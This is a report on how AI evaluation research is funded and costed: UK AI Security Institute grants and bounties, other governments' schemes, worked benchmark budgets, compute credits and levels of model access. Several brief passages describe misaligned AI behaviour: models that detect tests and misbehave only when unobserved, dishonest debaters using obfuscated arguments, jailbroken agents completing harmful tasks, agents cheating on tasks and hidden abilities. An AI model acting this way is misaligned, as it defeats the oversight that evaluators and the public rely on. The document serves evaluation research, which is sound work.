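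The AI Security Institute also keeps research on measurement itself in-house, though secrecy is a weaker reason for doing so. The work on its *Science of Evaluations* page includes a protocol for drawing out a model's abilities, a way to check automated graders, and HiBayES, a statistical method for evaluations with little data. HiBayES uses results from related tasks to steady an uncertain estimate. Suppose an agent passes a new hacking task on three of four attempts, or 75%, but passes similar tasks only 40% of the time. If the similar tasks carry as much weight as ten attempts at the new one, the estimate becomes (3 + 4) ÷ (4 + 10), or 50%. A hierarchical model of this kind estimates how much weight to give the other tasks from how widely results vary between them.

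Open Philanthropy's grant to Stanford for more robust benchmarks has a similar aim. The institute's researchers have the advantage of trying their methods on real tests of unreleased models. However, part of their job is to independently assess the quality of the institute's own measurements, and a foundation's grantee could do that more credibly.

### AI in hospitals, courts and phone networks

The AI Security Institute's first grant scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, funded 20 projects of up to £200,000 each, according to the institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. The projects study AI within systems people depend on, such as healthcare, finance and transport, and the scheme left out most model testing. One team is studying AI agents in judicial decisions, and another the risks of developing driverless cars with AI-generated data. Others work on disinformation during security incidents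 and on the skills people need to work safely alongside machines.

Judging by their titles, three of the 20 projects, or 15%, are mainly evaluations. Adding two projects on the behaviour of AI agents and one on overseeing language models in clinics brings the count to six, or 30%. Under the limit of £200,000 per project, the three clear cases cost at most £600,000 in total.

One of the three, at the University of Oxford, covers the evaluation and certification of agents that work through a computer's operating system. Such an agent can open files and change settings, so a test might check whether an agent asked to tidy a folder also deletes files it should have kept.

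Yali Du of King's College London leads a project on how groups of AI agents cooperate. Tests of single models can miss problems that arise between agents. For example, two pricing agents might each behave properly alone but both set high prices when they interact. The institute wanted to know whether such collusion could emerge without anyone designing it.

The third project, PRIV-LOC, assesses how well models that read both images and text can work out where a photograph was taken, and looks for ways to reduce the threat this poses to privacy. The team comes from Southampton, University College London and Queensland University of Technology.

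These questions are closer to everyday harms than most of what Open Philanthropy funded, so the scheme supported some of the work that catastrophe-focused foundations leave out. Its largest possible grant was about a tenth of what Open Philanthropy gave Stanford for one hacking benchmark. A grant of that size can pay one or two researchers for a year, but it would probably not be enough to hire dozens of professionals to write and attempt hard tasks.

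### The Challenge Fund

The AI Security Institute opened a £5 million Challenge Fund in March 2025, a few weeks after changing its name. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* described the focus as areas critical to national security, such as the misuse of AI. Grants ran from £50,000 to £200,000, according to the institute's *Grants*, so the fund could pay for 25 to 100 projects.

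ResearchConnect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists the fund's four priorities: safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. Safeguards are barriers against misuse, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Control means limiting and monitoring a model that may be trying to evade its overseers. Alignment means building a model that does not try to evade them. Safeguards, control and alignment are also the names of teams on the institute's solutions side.

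Evaluation was not a separate priority, but researchers need a test to show that a safeguard works. The institute's own AgentHarm benchmark, for example, measures whether agents refuse harmful tasks. Leading models were surprisingly willing to carry out malicious requests, even without a jailbreak. A simple jailbreak template worked on many agents, and the jailbroken agents could still complete harmful tasks with several steps.

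The fund closed to applications on 1 August 2025 (DSIT, 2025). There appears to be no public list of winners, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the money went to evaluation or which tests it produced. This is a weakness in a scheme of this size, because other funders cannot see which gaps remain.

### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute's largest programme for outsiders, the Alignment Project, began in July 2025 with £15 million. In February 2026 it announced its first 60 grants and total funding of £27 million from governments, foundations and companies, including OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Grants could be as large as £1 million, and the average would be £450,000 if the 60 projects shared the full £27 million.

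The AI Security Institute's alignment researchers helped set the questions. They start with a "safety case sketch", an outline of the argument that a system is safe, and look for claims that lack evidence. They then try to turn each gap into a well-defined problem for an established field such as theoretical computer science, the institute explained when it published its agenda. The Alignment Project says it deliberately chose areas the AI safety community underrates.

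ResearchConnect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists benchmark design as one of at least eleven priority areas. The institute's announcement describes three of the 60 projects: a safer design for AI systems, an economic study of incentives, and a method for making training more predictable. None of the three is mainly an evaluation, so evaluation is probably a minor part of the programme, although several other priority areas need tests of their own.

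The benchmarks that the AI Security Institute does want are unusual. Its problem list, *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, begins with scalable oversight, the problem of rewarding an AI system correctly when people cannot efficiently judge its work. A benchmark for this is hard to design because it needs a score, and nobody can easily say which answers are right.

Researchers can get around this difficulty by hiding information from the judge. Suppose an agent changes ten files in a program and the judge sees only six. The researchers see all ten, so they can count how often the judge rewards bad work. The hidden files stand in for what a human overseer would fail to understand in a much harder task. It is uncertain whether the results carry over to such tasks, because not seeing a file is different from misunderstanding it.

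The institute also wants a set of questions that expose a weakness in debate, a method of oversight in which two AI systems argue and a judge decides between them. On these questions, a dishonest system could win by making an "obfuscated argument", which is so long and tangled that its honest opponent cannot efficiently find the flaw, even if it can infer that one exists. Researchers could use the questions to check whether a new form of debate solves this problem.

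The institute also requests a benchmark of research advice whose scores are uncorrelated with general progress in AI. If a test's scores have a correlation of 0.9 with models' general ability, that ability accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of the variation, and the test adds little new information. Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks on which scores would rise as agents improved, but the institute is looking for problems that may remain as models get better, so this benchmark succeeds if its scores stay flat. The rest of the list is mostly about whether models could evade monitoring and other controls.

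One of the funded projects, at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, studies test awareness, a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it. The grant pays for five researchers to work full time for two years. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it takes a situation to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will see it misbehave in only 2% of tests. The team plans to release benchmarks for test awareness, methods for detecting it inside a model, and ways to reduce it.

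In the second project, Bei Jiang of the Canadian institute Amii will adapt statistical tools from other fields to study failures so rare that ordinary testing misses them. Hydrologists face a similar problem when they estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river records. Amii (2026) reports that the project gets $165,000, presumably in Canadian dollars, for one year with an option to extend. Schmidt Sciences, which also backs the Alignment Project, has asked for research on the same question.

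A planned second round did not open on schedule. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised one, and in March the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* still gave summer as the expected date. By August, the institute's *The Alignment Project* said that a similar programme in 2026 was "unlikely", although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason, but it said the first round had awarded more than £27 million, the whole sum announced in February, so a second round would probably have needed new money.

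### Paying for a finished test

In November 2024, the AI Security Institute offered a bounty for new tests of dangerous abilities. It invited outsiders to design evaluations of autonomous agents, or to sell it software that helps agents perform better. Applicants first submitted a design. Those the institute approved received £2,000 for compute and built the evaluation, and they earned the full payment only if the result met the institute's criteria. The institute said it expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or about £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task, which implies between 15 and 150 hours of work.

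Grants pay researchers to attempt a study, while bounties pay mostly for results. The difference is slightly smaller for the UK institute's grants because it pays them monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones. But a grantee who does a sound study and finds nothing still gets paid, whereas someone who builds an evaluation for a bounty may keep only the compute money if it fails the institute's checks. If a 60-hour bounty task pays £9,000 and the work has a one-in-three chance of acceptance, the expected payment is £3,000, or £50 an hour.

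Bounties therefore suit people who already know how to build such tests and can accept losing a few weeks' work. They also favour questions with a clear end point. For example, an engineer can deliver a task that tests whether an agent can rent a server, and the institute can run it to see whether it works. A bounty would not work for explaining why test scores fail to predict real behaviour, because neither side could say beforehand what would count as success. A grant better suits a doctoral student who needs a year to find out whether an idea is any good.

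This approach appeals to the institute mainly because it keeps control. The institute supplied the technical standard, gave feedback during the work and required agent software to run on Inspect, its own testing framework. It can also keep the questions private. The institute has similarly used crowds to find weaknesses, including in a public contest in 2025 for attacks on AI agents.

The UK government contracts out larger pieces of work. In July 2025 it awarded Rethink Priorities UK a £5 million contract to help the institute with research and evaluations on hacking and autonomous agents, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). Officials gave quality 70% of the marks, price 20% and social value 10%. The contract was worth as much as the entire Challenge Fund, and more than eight times the maximum that the three projects clearly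 about evaluation could have received from the Systemic Safety Grants. Counting only grants would therefore badly understate how much the government spends on outside evaluation.

Another part of the UK government is offering to become an early customer for technology that tests the security of AI agents, according to the government's *100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. This is also a purchase, and it is aimed at products past the early research stage.

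### The United States, the European Union and Canada

The United States separates testing from research grants more sharply than the UK does. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, mainly tests models and develops guidance. In 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with the UK. It also helped judge the UK's contest for attacks on AI agents, according to Gray Swan (2025).

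American academics usually apply to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research across the sciences. Its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which opened in 2023 with support from Open Philanthropy, invited researchers to design systems whose safety they could demonstrate. Evaluation was part of that demonstration, so a team might build a robot controller and then test or prove that it stays within safe limits. Academics have more freedom to choose their questions under this programme than under a call written by a testing agency. However, their research is less closely connected to frontier models, because the NSF does not test them.

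The EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so it needs evidence about particular legal duties. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance, buying specified services rather than inviting research ideas. The contracts covered weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation (which had its own contract), wider social risks, and software for testing agents.

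The EU also funds evaluation through programmes with other aims. The European Innovation Council's Accelerator, which backs small companies with new technology, partly funded *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a collection of tests for cybersecurity agents. Such funding can produce useful benchmarks, but companies tend to choose ones that fit their products, and few would build a test of whether people can oversee an AI that does research better than any human.

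Canada has tied some of its funding to the UK's list of questions. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, runs a research programme for the Canadian AI Safety Institute and used it to fund four researchers, including Jiang, through the Alignment Project. Canada gets a ready-made agenda and a share in an international programme, and the money still goes to researchers in Canada. But the two governments risk missing the same questions. If each ran its own competition, an idea rejected by one could still be funded by the other.

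### How public money steers the questions

Public funders have to justify spending by their mandate, which can change quickly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the UK institute moved from broad AI safety towards national security within 15 months. According to Startups Magazine, when the institute changed its name, it also set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry.

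The grants also shifted partly towards security. The first scheme paid for research on workers, courts and privacy, while ministers presented the second, the Challenge Fund, as a defence against security threats. But societal resilience was still one of the fund's four priorities, and the institute's 2025 agenda introduced its own research on people's reliance on AI and on unstable markets. A university group that wants to test hiring software for bias would still have to present the bias as a threat to society's resilience, which is awkward if the harm falls on one applicant at a time.

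A focus on national security brings benefits that foundations cannot offer. The institute can learn from security agencies which steps in a cyberattack are hardest and build tests around them. Its findings go directly to ministers and allied governments, while a foundation's grantee may have to spend months finding an official who will read the result. The institute's Challenge Fund grantees may also see their methods help test real models. But foundations usually have no reason to keep a test secret for the state, and they can fund work that embarrasses a government.

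Eligibility rules also affect what gets studied. The UK's Systemic Safety Grants were for UK-based research organisations, which could include foreign partners where appropriate. The Challenge Fund accepted universities and nonprofits from any country but not companies, which excluded for-profit evaluators such as Vals AI. The Alignment Project was open to any university, start-up, nonprofit or independent team in the world, according to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, and each funder in the coalition could score proposals by its own criteria. These rules suited projects that draw on economics or pure mathematics, whose researchers may never have worked with an AI safety group.

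Paying in arrears also favours organisations with cash reserves, though less visibly. A one-year, £200,000 project spends about £16,700 a month, and the grantee has to cover at least the first month before the government reimburses anything. A university can do this easily, but a three-person nonprofit may not have the cash, even if it would write the better test. The institute will consider one advance payment only in exceptional circumstances.

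Public budgets are fairly predictable in total but less so for any one programme. DSIT plans to give the institute £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, down from £66 million the year before. Within a flat budget, new grants compete with salaries and the rising cost of testing more capable models. The total can also jump after an alarming event. In October 2026, after security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, the government promised the institute another £120 million, two years' worth of its planned budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That money may pay for more grants, but researchers planning for a second Alignment Project round in the summer could not have known it was coming.

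Foundations can change course abruptly too, as Open Philanthropy did when it stopped publishing detailed calls for evaluation work. Having both government and foundation funders gives researchers some protection, particularly when the funders' priorities differ. Most of Open Philanthropy's technical safety money in 2024 went to evaluation. It gave about $12 million that year to technical alignment and oversight, according to *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* in Transformer, whose publisher gets most of its funding from Open Philanthropy. The Alignment Project's initial £15 million exceeded that and went to a field with comparatively little private money. A researcher planning a large benchmark of dangerous abilities still had a better chance of getting a foundation grant or a government contract than funding from the Alignment Project.

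## What does an evaluation cost, and how do compute credits cover it?

A new benchmark of agents' abilities is expensive mainly because people must be paid to write the tasks and attempt them. Running the models usually costs less, but it is the expense that funders and labs can most easily cover in kind.

### A worked budget

An evaluation budget covers five main costs. The first three are specialists to write and check the tasks, compute for models to attempt them, and skilled people to attempt the same tasks as a human baseline. The other two are engineers to build the software that runs the tasks and scores the attempts, and security to keep the tasks out of models' training data and protect any unreleased model that a lab has shared.

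The cost of the model runs follows a simple formula:

run cost = models × tasks × repeats × cost per run

The budget below is an illustration with invented but plausible prices.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task writing | 100 tasks × 40 hours × $100 | $400,000 |
| Human baselines | 100 tasks × 3 people × 8 hours × $100 | $240,000 |
| Model runs | 10 models × 100 tasks × 5 repeats × $20 | $100,000 |
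| Engineering | 1 engineer for 8 months at $12,500 a month | $100,000 |
| Security | Private storage and access controls | $30,000 |
| Total | | $870,000 |

The model runs account for about 11% of the total. Forty hours of writing per task is well within the range implied by the UK AI Security Institute's bounty. At the bounty's rates, 100 tasks would cost between £300,000 and £1.5 million.

Each extra model adds $10,000 to this budget, and each extra repeat of the whole test adds $20,000. An extra task costs $7,400, because someone has to write it and three people have to attempt it before any model does. Replacing a leaked task costs $6,400, not including the cost of running the models again.

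Real baselines can easily cost more than the table suggests, because some attempts fail. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, recorded their screens to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for success and speed. The paper reports 286 usable successes from about 460 attempts on one large group of tasks. At that rate, three successes per task would take almost five attempts, and the $240,000 would rise to about $386,000 if failed attempts took as long as successful ones. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a METR researcher said the organisation had spent more than $150,000 on baselines, not counting the software for collecting them or the bounties for tasks.

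Nobody had completed that contributor's task under METR's supervision, so METR estimated its length, mainly from the hours that a tester reported. The contributor had recruited the tester, and both earned more if the reported hours were higher. The contributor was confident that the tester had been honest, but distrusted the arrangement. METR's data also listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. Even so, when the contributor repeated the analysis without any of the tasks whose lengths were estimated, the overall trend barely changed.

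The later *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) similarly found that the rate of progress changed by less than 10% however the human times were treated. The estimated ability of each model was less stable, rising by 28% to 47% once the analysis accounted for failed human attempts. A funder interested only in the speed of progress can therefore spend less on baselines, but one that wants to know whether a model has passed a fixed threshold should not.

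### How many tasks are enough?

The standard error of a pass rate is the typical distance between the measured score and the score on an endless supply of similar tasks. If the tasks are independent, it equals √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the pass rate and n the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. At a pass rate of 50%, it is 5 percentage points with 100 tasks and about 11 with 20. Cutting the illustrated benchmark from 100 tasks to 20 would save $592,000 but more than double the standard error.

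Repeating tasks is a poor substitute for adding new ones because an agent often gets the same result each time. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent passes half its attempts on the mixed tasks, running 20 tasks five times each gives a standard error of 9.6 percentage points, while running 100 tasks once each gives 5 points for the same number of runs. Even with endless repeats, 20 tasks would leave an error of about 9 points, because the score would still depend on which 20 tasks were chosen.

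In the illustration, going from one repeat to five on all 100 tasks costs $80,000 and reduces the error only from 5 points to 4.3. Some repeats are still worth paying for because they show whether an agent is reliable. They also help more when two models attempt the same tasks, since a hard task lowers both scores.

METR had to make the same trade-off. Its researcher said that it had built the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, because good tasks are so expensive to write. When the task contributor limited part of the analysis to the 32 of 170 tasks that were fully private, the error bars grew by a factor of about √(170 ÷ 32), or 2.3. Besides costing money, restricting an evaluation to private tasks therefore makes its results less precise, unless the funder pays for many more of them.

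Several teams have looked for cheaper ways to use existing tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposed running new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had passed, because a task that all agents pass or all fail does little to distinguish better agents from worse ones. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and mostly preserved the agents' ranking. In the paper's hardest test, where the new agents used unfamiliar software, the best selection methods still ranked about 90% of pairs of agents correctly.

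Random selection also works fairly well for ranking. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) drew 500 random samples of 15 tasks per benchmark. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking, at an estimated 82% lower cost. With 30 tasks, the correlation was 0.98.

*EarlyEval* (2026) shortens the runs themselves. A program trained on the behaviour of earlier agents predicts whether a run will succeed and stops it early. On two benchmarks, it saved 13% to 25% of the agents' steps and predicted 89% to 97% of outcomes correctly. The savings are modest, and the approach seems risky when testing for dangerous abilities, because stopping early could miss an unexpected late success, which may be what the evaluator is looking for.

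These shortcuts are better suited to leaderboards than to safety thresholds. In Ndzomga's tests, shorter benchmarks predicted agents' scores much less accurately than their ranking, especially for agents unlike the earlier ones. The ranking is enough for a buyer choosing between two agents, but a regulator checking whether a model passes 50% of hacking tasks needs an accurate score. The methods of Ndzomga and *EarlyEval* also need results from earlier agents, which a newly funded benchmark does not have, so someone must first pay for full runs.

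Even the full rankings are often less certain than they look. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) examined seven agent benchmarks and listed the best available agent at each price. Moving from one of these agents to a more expensive one appeared to improve performance in 35 cases, but 27 of those improvements were too small to distinguish from chance.

### What recent evaluations cost

The best public record of running costs comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton-led project with funding from Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine existing benchmarks. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each. Costs varied widely by benchmark. An evaluation averaged $13 on the cheapest, which covers scientific data analysis, and more than $450 on Online Mind2Web, which tests agents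 on websites.

The project generally ran each combination of model and agent software only once. Five repeats would have cost about $200,000. Kapoor and colleagues also left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they estimated that testing it would cost about $20,000, half as much as everything else combined. A limited compute budget can therefore leave funders without results for one of the most capable models, which is often the one they most want to know about.

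Using the same leaderboard's data, Ndzomga found that the median cost of running one agent through SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 software repairs, was $163. The cost per task ranged from 8 cents to $32, depending mostly on the model and the software around it. The median cost of testing one agent on all the leaderboard benchmarks in the study was about $800. The $20 per run in the illustrated budget is therefore high for a typical 2025 benchmark but normal for an expensive model on a long task.

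Spending more does not reliably produce a better score. On Online Mind2Web, one agent cost $171 to test and another $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. In 21 of 36 comparisons, letting a model reason for longer did not improve its accuracy. An evaluator who wants to measure a model's best performance may still have to pay to test it with both shorter and longer reasoning, since nobody knows beforehand which will do better.

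The newest models show a similar spread. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested models on 555 customer-management tasks in October 2026. Testing Claude Opus 5 cost $191, and it passed 82.7%. Testing GPT-5.6 Luna cost $4.77, and it passed 80.7%. The standard error of each score is about 1.6 points, so the 2-point difference could well be due to chance. The costs exclude the models that played the customers and graded the results.

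Choosing which tasks to run also costs money. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compared ways of picking a fifth of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One method cost $47 and another, in which a language model judged the tasks, cost $80. A budget based only on the number of tasks would be the same for both methods.

Engineering costs are harder to find in published accounts, but Kapoor and colleagues describe the work. Setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week, and running it on one machine could take weeks more. They wrote software that spread the runs over hundreds of rented machines and cut the wait to hours. They had to discard one set of runs they had already paid for, after discovering that the agent's instructions contained questions from the test. Reading a sample of the records before starting the full set would have been much cheaper.

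METR's process also takes far more staff time than you would expect from the number of runs. METR runs each model six times on each task, for a total of about 1,000 runs, which should take about a day. In practice it takes at least one to two weeks, because software breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people check runs in which the agent may have cheated. To test open-weight models, METR also has to find providers that do not keep its data, because many of its tasks are private.

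### Falling prices and longer tasks

The price of running a benchmark at a fixed level of performance has fallen fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of five tests of mathematics, science and games. They estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the cost fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, a score of 75% cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025, or about $59 for the whole test. Less than 18 months later, the same score cost $0.0004 per question, or about 8 cents for the whole test.

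How fast costs fall depends on the test and on how recently models first reached a given score. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. They fell 66% in the first quarter after models reached a new level of performance, but only 32% a quarter two years later. Earlier estimates varied even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that put the yearly fall in token prices between 10-fold and 1,000-fold, and another that found falls of about 24-fold and 3-fold on two mathematics tests.

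Independent evaluators cannot count on saving that much, because their job is usually to test the newest models on tasks those models can barely do, and these tasks must get longer as the models improve. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the length of task models can handle, measured by the time a skilled person needs, has been growing about 10-fold a year, up from about 3-fold a year before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

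Suppose the cost of a run rises in proportion to task length, while the price of each unit of AI work falls 13-fold in a year. If tasks became 10 times longer over that year, the $20 run would cost about $15, and the runs in the example would cost about $77,000 instead of $100,000. The human baselines would rise from $240,000 to $2.4 million, because each person would need 80 hours per task. If task length only tripled, the runs would cost about $23,000 and the baselines $720,000. In either case, the baselines would take up a much larger share of the budget.

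The calculation probably underestimates the cost of the runs. Epoch AI's trend follows the price of the cheapest model that reaches an old score, but a lab can charge a premium for a new model. A reader of Roodman and Bye's post also argued that open-ended work requires retries, checks and human approval, and that their cost will fall more slowly than the cost of the model's answers. Another pointed out that investors' money may be keeping prices artificially low.

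Some evidence suggests that longer tasks have remained affordable. An analysis published by Redwood Research found that the length of tasks that models could complete kept doubling about every three months, even when counting only successes that cost less than a fixed fraction of the human cost. The analysis includes the caveat that models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length. Evaluators also have to pay for failed runs, including those in which agents work until they run out of time or tokens.

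Some research tasks also need experiments that cost more than the model itself. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a METR test in which agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. METR counts the cost of the agent, the experiments and any human labour. People spend about $2,500 for each 1% of improvement, or $10,000 for 4%. If an evaluator gave an agent $10,000 per run, testing ten models five times each would cost $500,000 for that one task.

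A shortage of long tasks already limits what evaluators can measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took contractors eight hours or less, so METR needed new ones. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6 could handle tasks of about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. More compute would hardly have narrowed the 5-to-66-hour range, because the test had too few tasks that the model could not do.

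### Ways of supplying compute

The simplest way to cover compute is to include the money in the grant, as Open Philanthropy did in its 2023 benchmark call. Cash suits projects that compare models from several labs or repeat tests with each new model, because the grantee can choose which models to pay for. The grantee can also choose a provider that doesn't store private tasks.

The disadvantages are mostly administrative. A university may have to approve each supplier, and it usually charges the grant overhead on what it spends. Schmidt Sciences limits overhead to 10%, so overhead on $100,000 of compute adds at most $10,000 to the grant. At a hypothetical rate of 50%, it would add $50,000.

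Schmidt Sciences lets applicants choose between money for compute and time on its own computing resources, which include advanced AI chips and large-scale storage, subject to availability and terms. These machines can run open-weight models but not Claude or GPT models, whose weights the labs keep private. Researchers can use them for experiments that ordinary access to a commercial model rarely allows. For example, they could train one copy of a model on a benchmark's questions and another on different material, then compare the two to measure how much training on the questions raises the score. They can also study a model's internal workings or keep confidential tasks entirely on machines that the funder controls.

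Schmidt Sciences also offers credits for commercial models and help from software engineers. The engineering help may be more useful than the credits to a small university group, because such groups can often find money for a few thousand runs but can't find an engineer to organise them.

Grants from the UK's Alignment Project can include cloud credits. The AI Security Institute (AISI) agrees a package of cash, credits and expert help with each successful applicant, based on the project's length and technical needs. Because AISI normally pays cash monthly in arrears, credits spare a small team from paying its cloud bills up front. They suit evaluations that run many agents at once on separate machines, as well as experiments with open-weight models. They cover commercial models only if the cloud provider sells those models and accepts credits for them.

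National research computing programs give academics time on shared public machines. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot led by the National Science Foundation in January 2024, and private companies also contribute resources to it. The UK's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. These machines are best for large, planned experiments on open-weight models, such as testing whether safety training survives further training at several model sizes. They are less useful for testing a commercial model in the week of its release. Researchers normally apply for computer time separately from their grant, so they may have funding for staff but still have to wait for computer time.

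The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on emerging technologies, offers grants, compute and office space through its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*. Grants are typically $30,000 to $100,000, and selected projects can use private local machines. The institute strongly prefers people who will work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin, and considers applications for money alone only in exceptional cases. The program could suit a small team testing a model on sensitive data, but not one tied to a university elsewhere.

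AI companies can also give credits for their own services. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training open-weight models. The company had recently released its open-weight Inkling models and wanted research on how safe such models remain after others modify them. One suggested use is to fine-tune a model as an attacker might, to see whether a dangerous ability is missing or only hidden. Researchers cannot run this test through an API that only returns answers.

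OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in API credits for 14 six-month projects, chosen from more than 400 responses. That averages about $71,000 in cash and up to $71,000 in credits per project. Only a few of the projects are evaluations, including a trial of an AI system for organising medical records at a hospital in São Paulo. Cash has to cover most of what makes that trial difficult, such as clinicians' time.

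The table compares the usual terms, though each scheme sets its own.

| Source | Choice of model | Expiry | How its value is counted | Administrative work | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash in the grant | Any model on sale | End of the grant | Price actually paid | Purchasing and overhead | Low |
| Funder's own cluster | Open-weight | Depends on availability | Machine time | Installing and running models | On the funder |
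| Cloud credits | Open-weight, and any model the cloud sells | Often a fixed date | Cloud's list price | Setting up and monitoring machines | On one cloud |
| National computing | Mostly open-weight | End of the allocation | Machine time | Separate application | On public allocation |
| Lab credits | Models the lab offers | Often a fixed date | Lab's list price | Usually light | On one lab |

Expiry dates on credits matter more when prices are falling. If the cost of reaching a given score falls 13-fold in a year, it falls about 3.6-fold in six months, so a grantee with cash might do well to wait. A grantee with expiring credits may have to run the tests before the tasks are ready. Credits also buy more when a provider cuts its prices. OpenAI had cut the price of o3 by 80% by the time Kapoor and colleagues wrote, so a dollar of credit bought five times as much use of the model as before.

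Funders should not count credits at face value when they compare grants. Suppose a lab gives $50,000 in credits, but the grantee could do the same work with another company's model for $20,000. The credits are then worth about $20,000 to the grantee, and their cost to the lab may be different again. Free machine time can have the opposite effect and make an evaluation look cheaper than it was. *CRM-Agent-Bench* avoids this by leaving the cost of its self-hosted models blank and noting that the cost was not zero.

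Dependence on a provider can also affect the results. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies replace the model behind an existing name without notice. A researcher with a downloaded model can repeat the test a year later on the same weights, but one who used an API may not be able to. Researchers who pay for access face this problem as well as those who use credits, although those who pay can switch providers more easily.

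Lab credits can also distort comparisons by making one lab's models cheaper to test than another's. OpenAI gave Kapoor and colleagues credits for testing its models, and the test they skipped for lack of money was of an Anthropic model. It is unclear whether the credits affected that decision. When only some labs pay for tests of their models, an evaluator needs some unrestricted cash to treat them all equally.

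Even if the credits were valid for every model, the maximum Tinker grant would cover half the cost of the illustrated benchmark's model runs, or about 6% of its whole budget. It would not pay for task writers or human baselines. Credits are worth much more to a team that already has good tasks and wants to see how further training changes its results. A funder that offers only credits will therefore tend to get new experiments on existing tasks, and will still need cash for the long tasks that evaluators lack.

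## How do grantees get access to the models they test?

Grantees can use cash and credits to buy only the access that labs already sell. A grantee who wants to test an unreleased model, or a version that never refuses a request, needs the lab's consent, which a foundation cannot compel. When METR ran its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, it worked under non-disclosure agreements and lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect a release. METR later said that it should not be thought of as having audited either model.

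Labs have since become more open with METR. Those that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the unedited text of the models' reasoning. But they did so voluntarily, and METR could disclose non-public facts only with their approval.

Public money doesn't guarantee access either. Until October 2026 the US government blocked American labs from giving their models to the UK AI Security Institute for early testing, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*.

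### What each level of access makes answerable

An evaluator's access may range from an ordinary customer's account to the records of a model's training. For each level of access, the table gives one question that is hard or impossible to answer with less.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | A question it makes answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Public API | The model's answers to any prompt | How often does an agent complete a given hacking task? |
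| Token probabilities | The chance of each possible next word or part of a word | How likely is a dangerous reply that almost never appears? |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on chosen examples | Is the model hiding an ability that a little training would bring out? |
| Version without refusals | Answers to harmful requests | Could the model help a novice make a pathogen if its safeguards failed? |
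| Internal activations | The numbers inside the model as it works | Does the model register internally that it is in a test? |
| Full weights | A copy to run and alter | Can an attacker strip out the safety training by editing the model? |
| Unreleased checkpoints | Versions saved during training | When did a bad behaviour first appear? |
| Training records | Training data, rewards and logs of the model's attempts | Did the training reward that behaviour? |

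Labs don't always grant access in this order. For example, a lab may let an evaluator send prompts to an unreleased checkpoint but not fine-tune it or see its activations.

Access to token probabilities mainly saves evaluators work. Suppose a model has a 0.02% chance of beginning its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure". An evaluator would have to sample about 15,000 replies to expect three that do. If the lab reveals the probabilities, a single call gives the same information, although the model might still refuse later in the reply.

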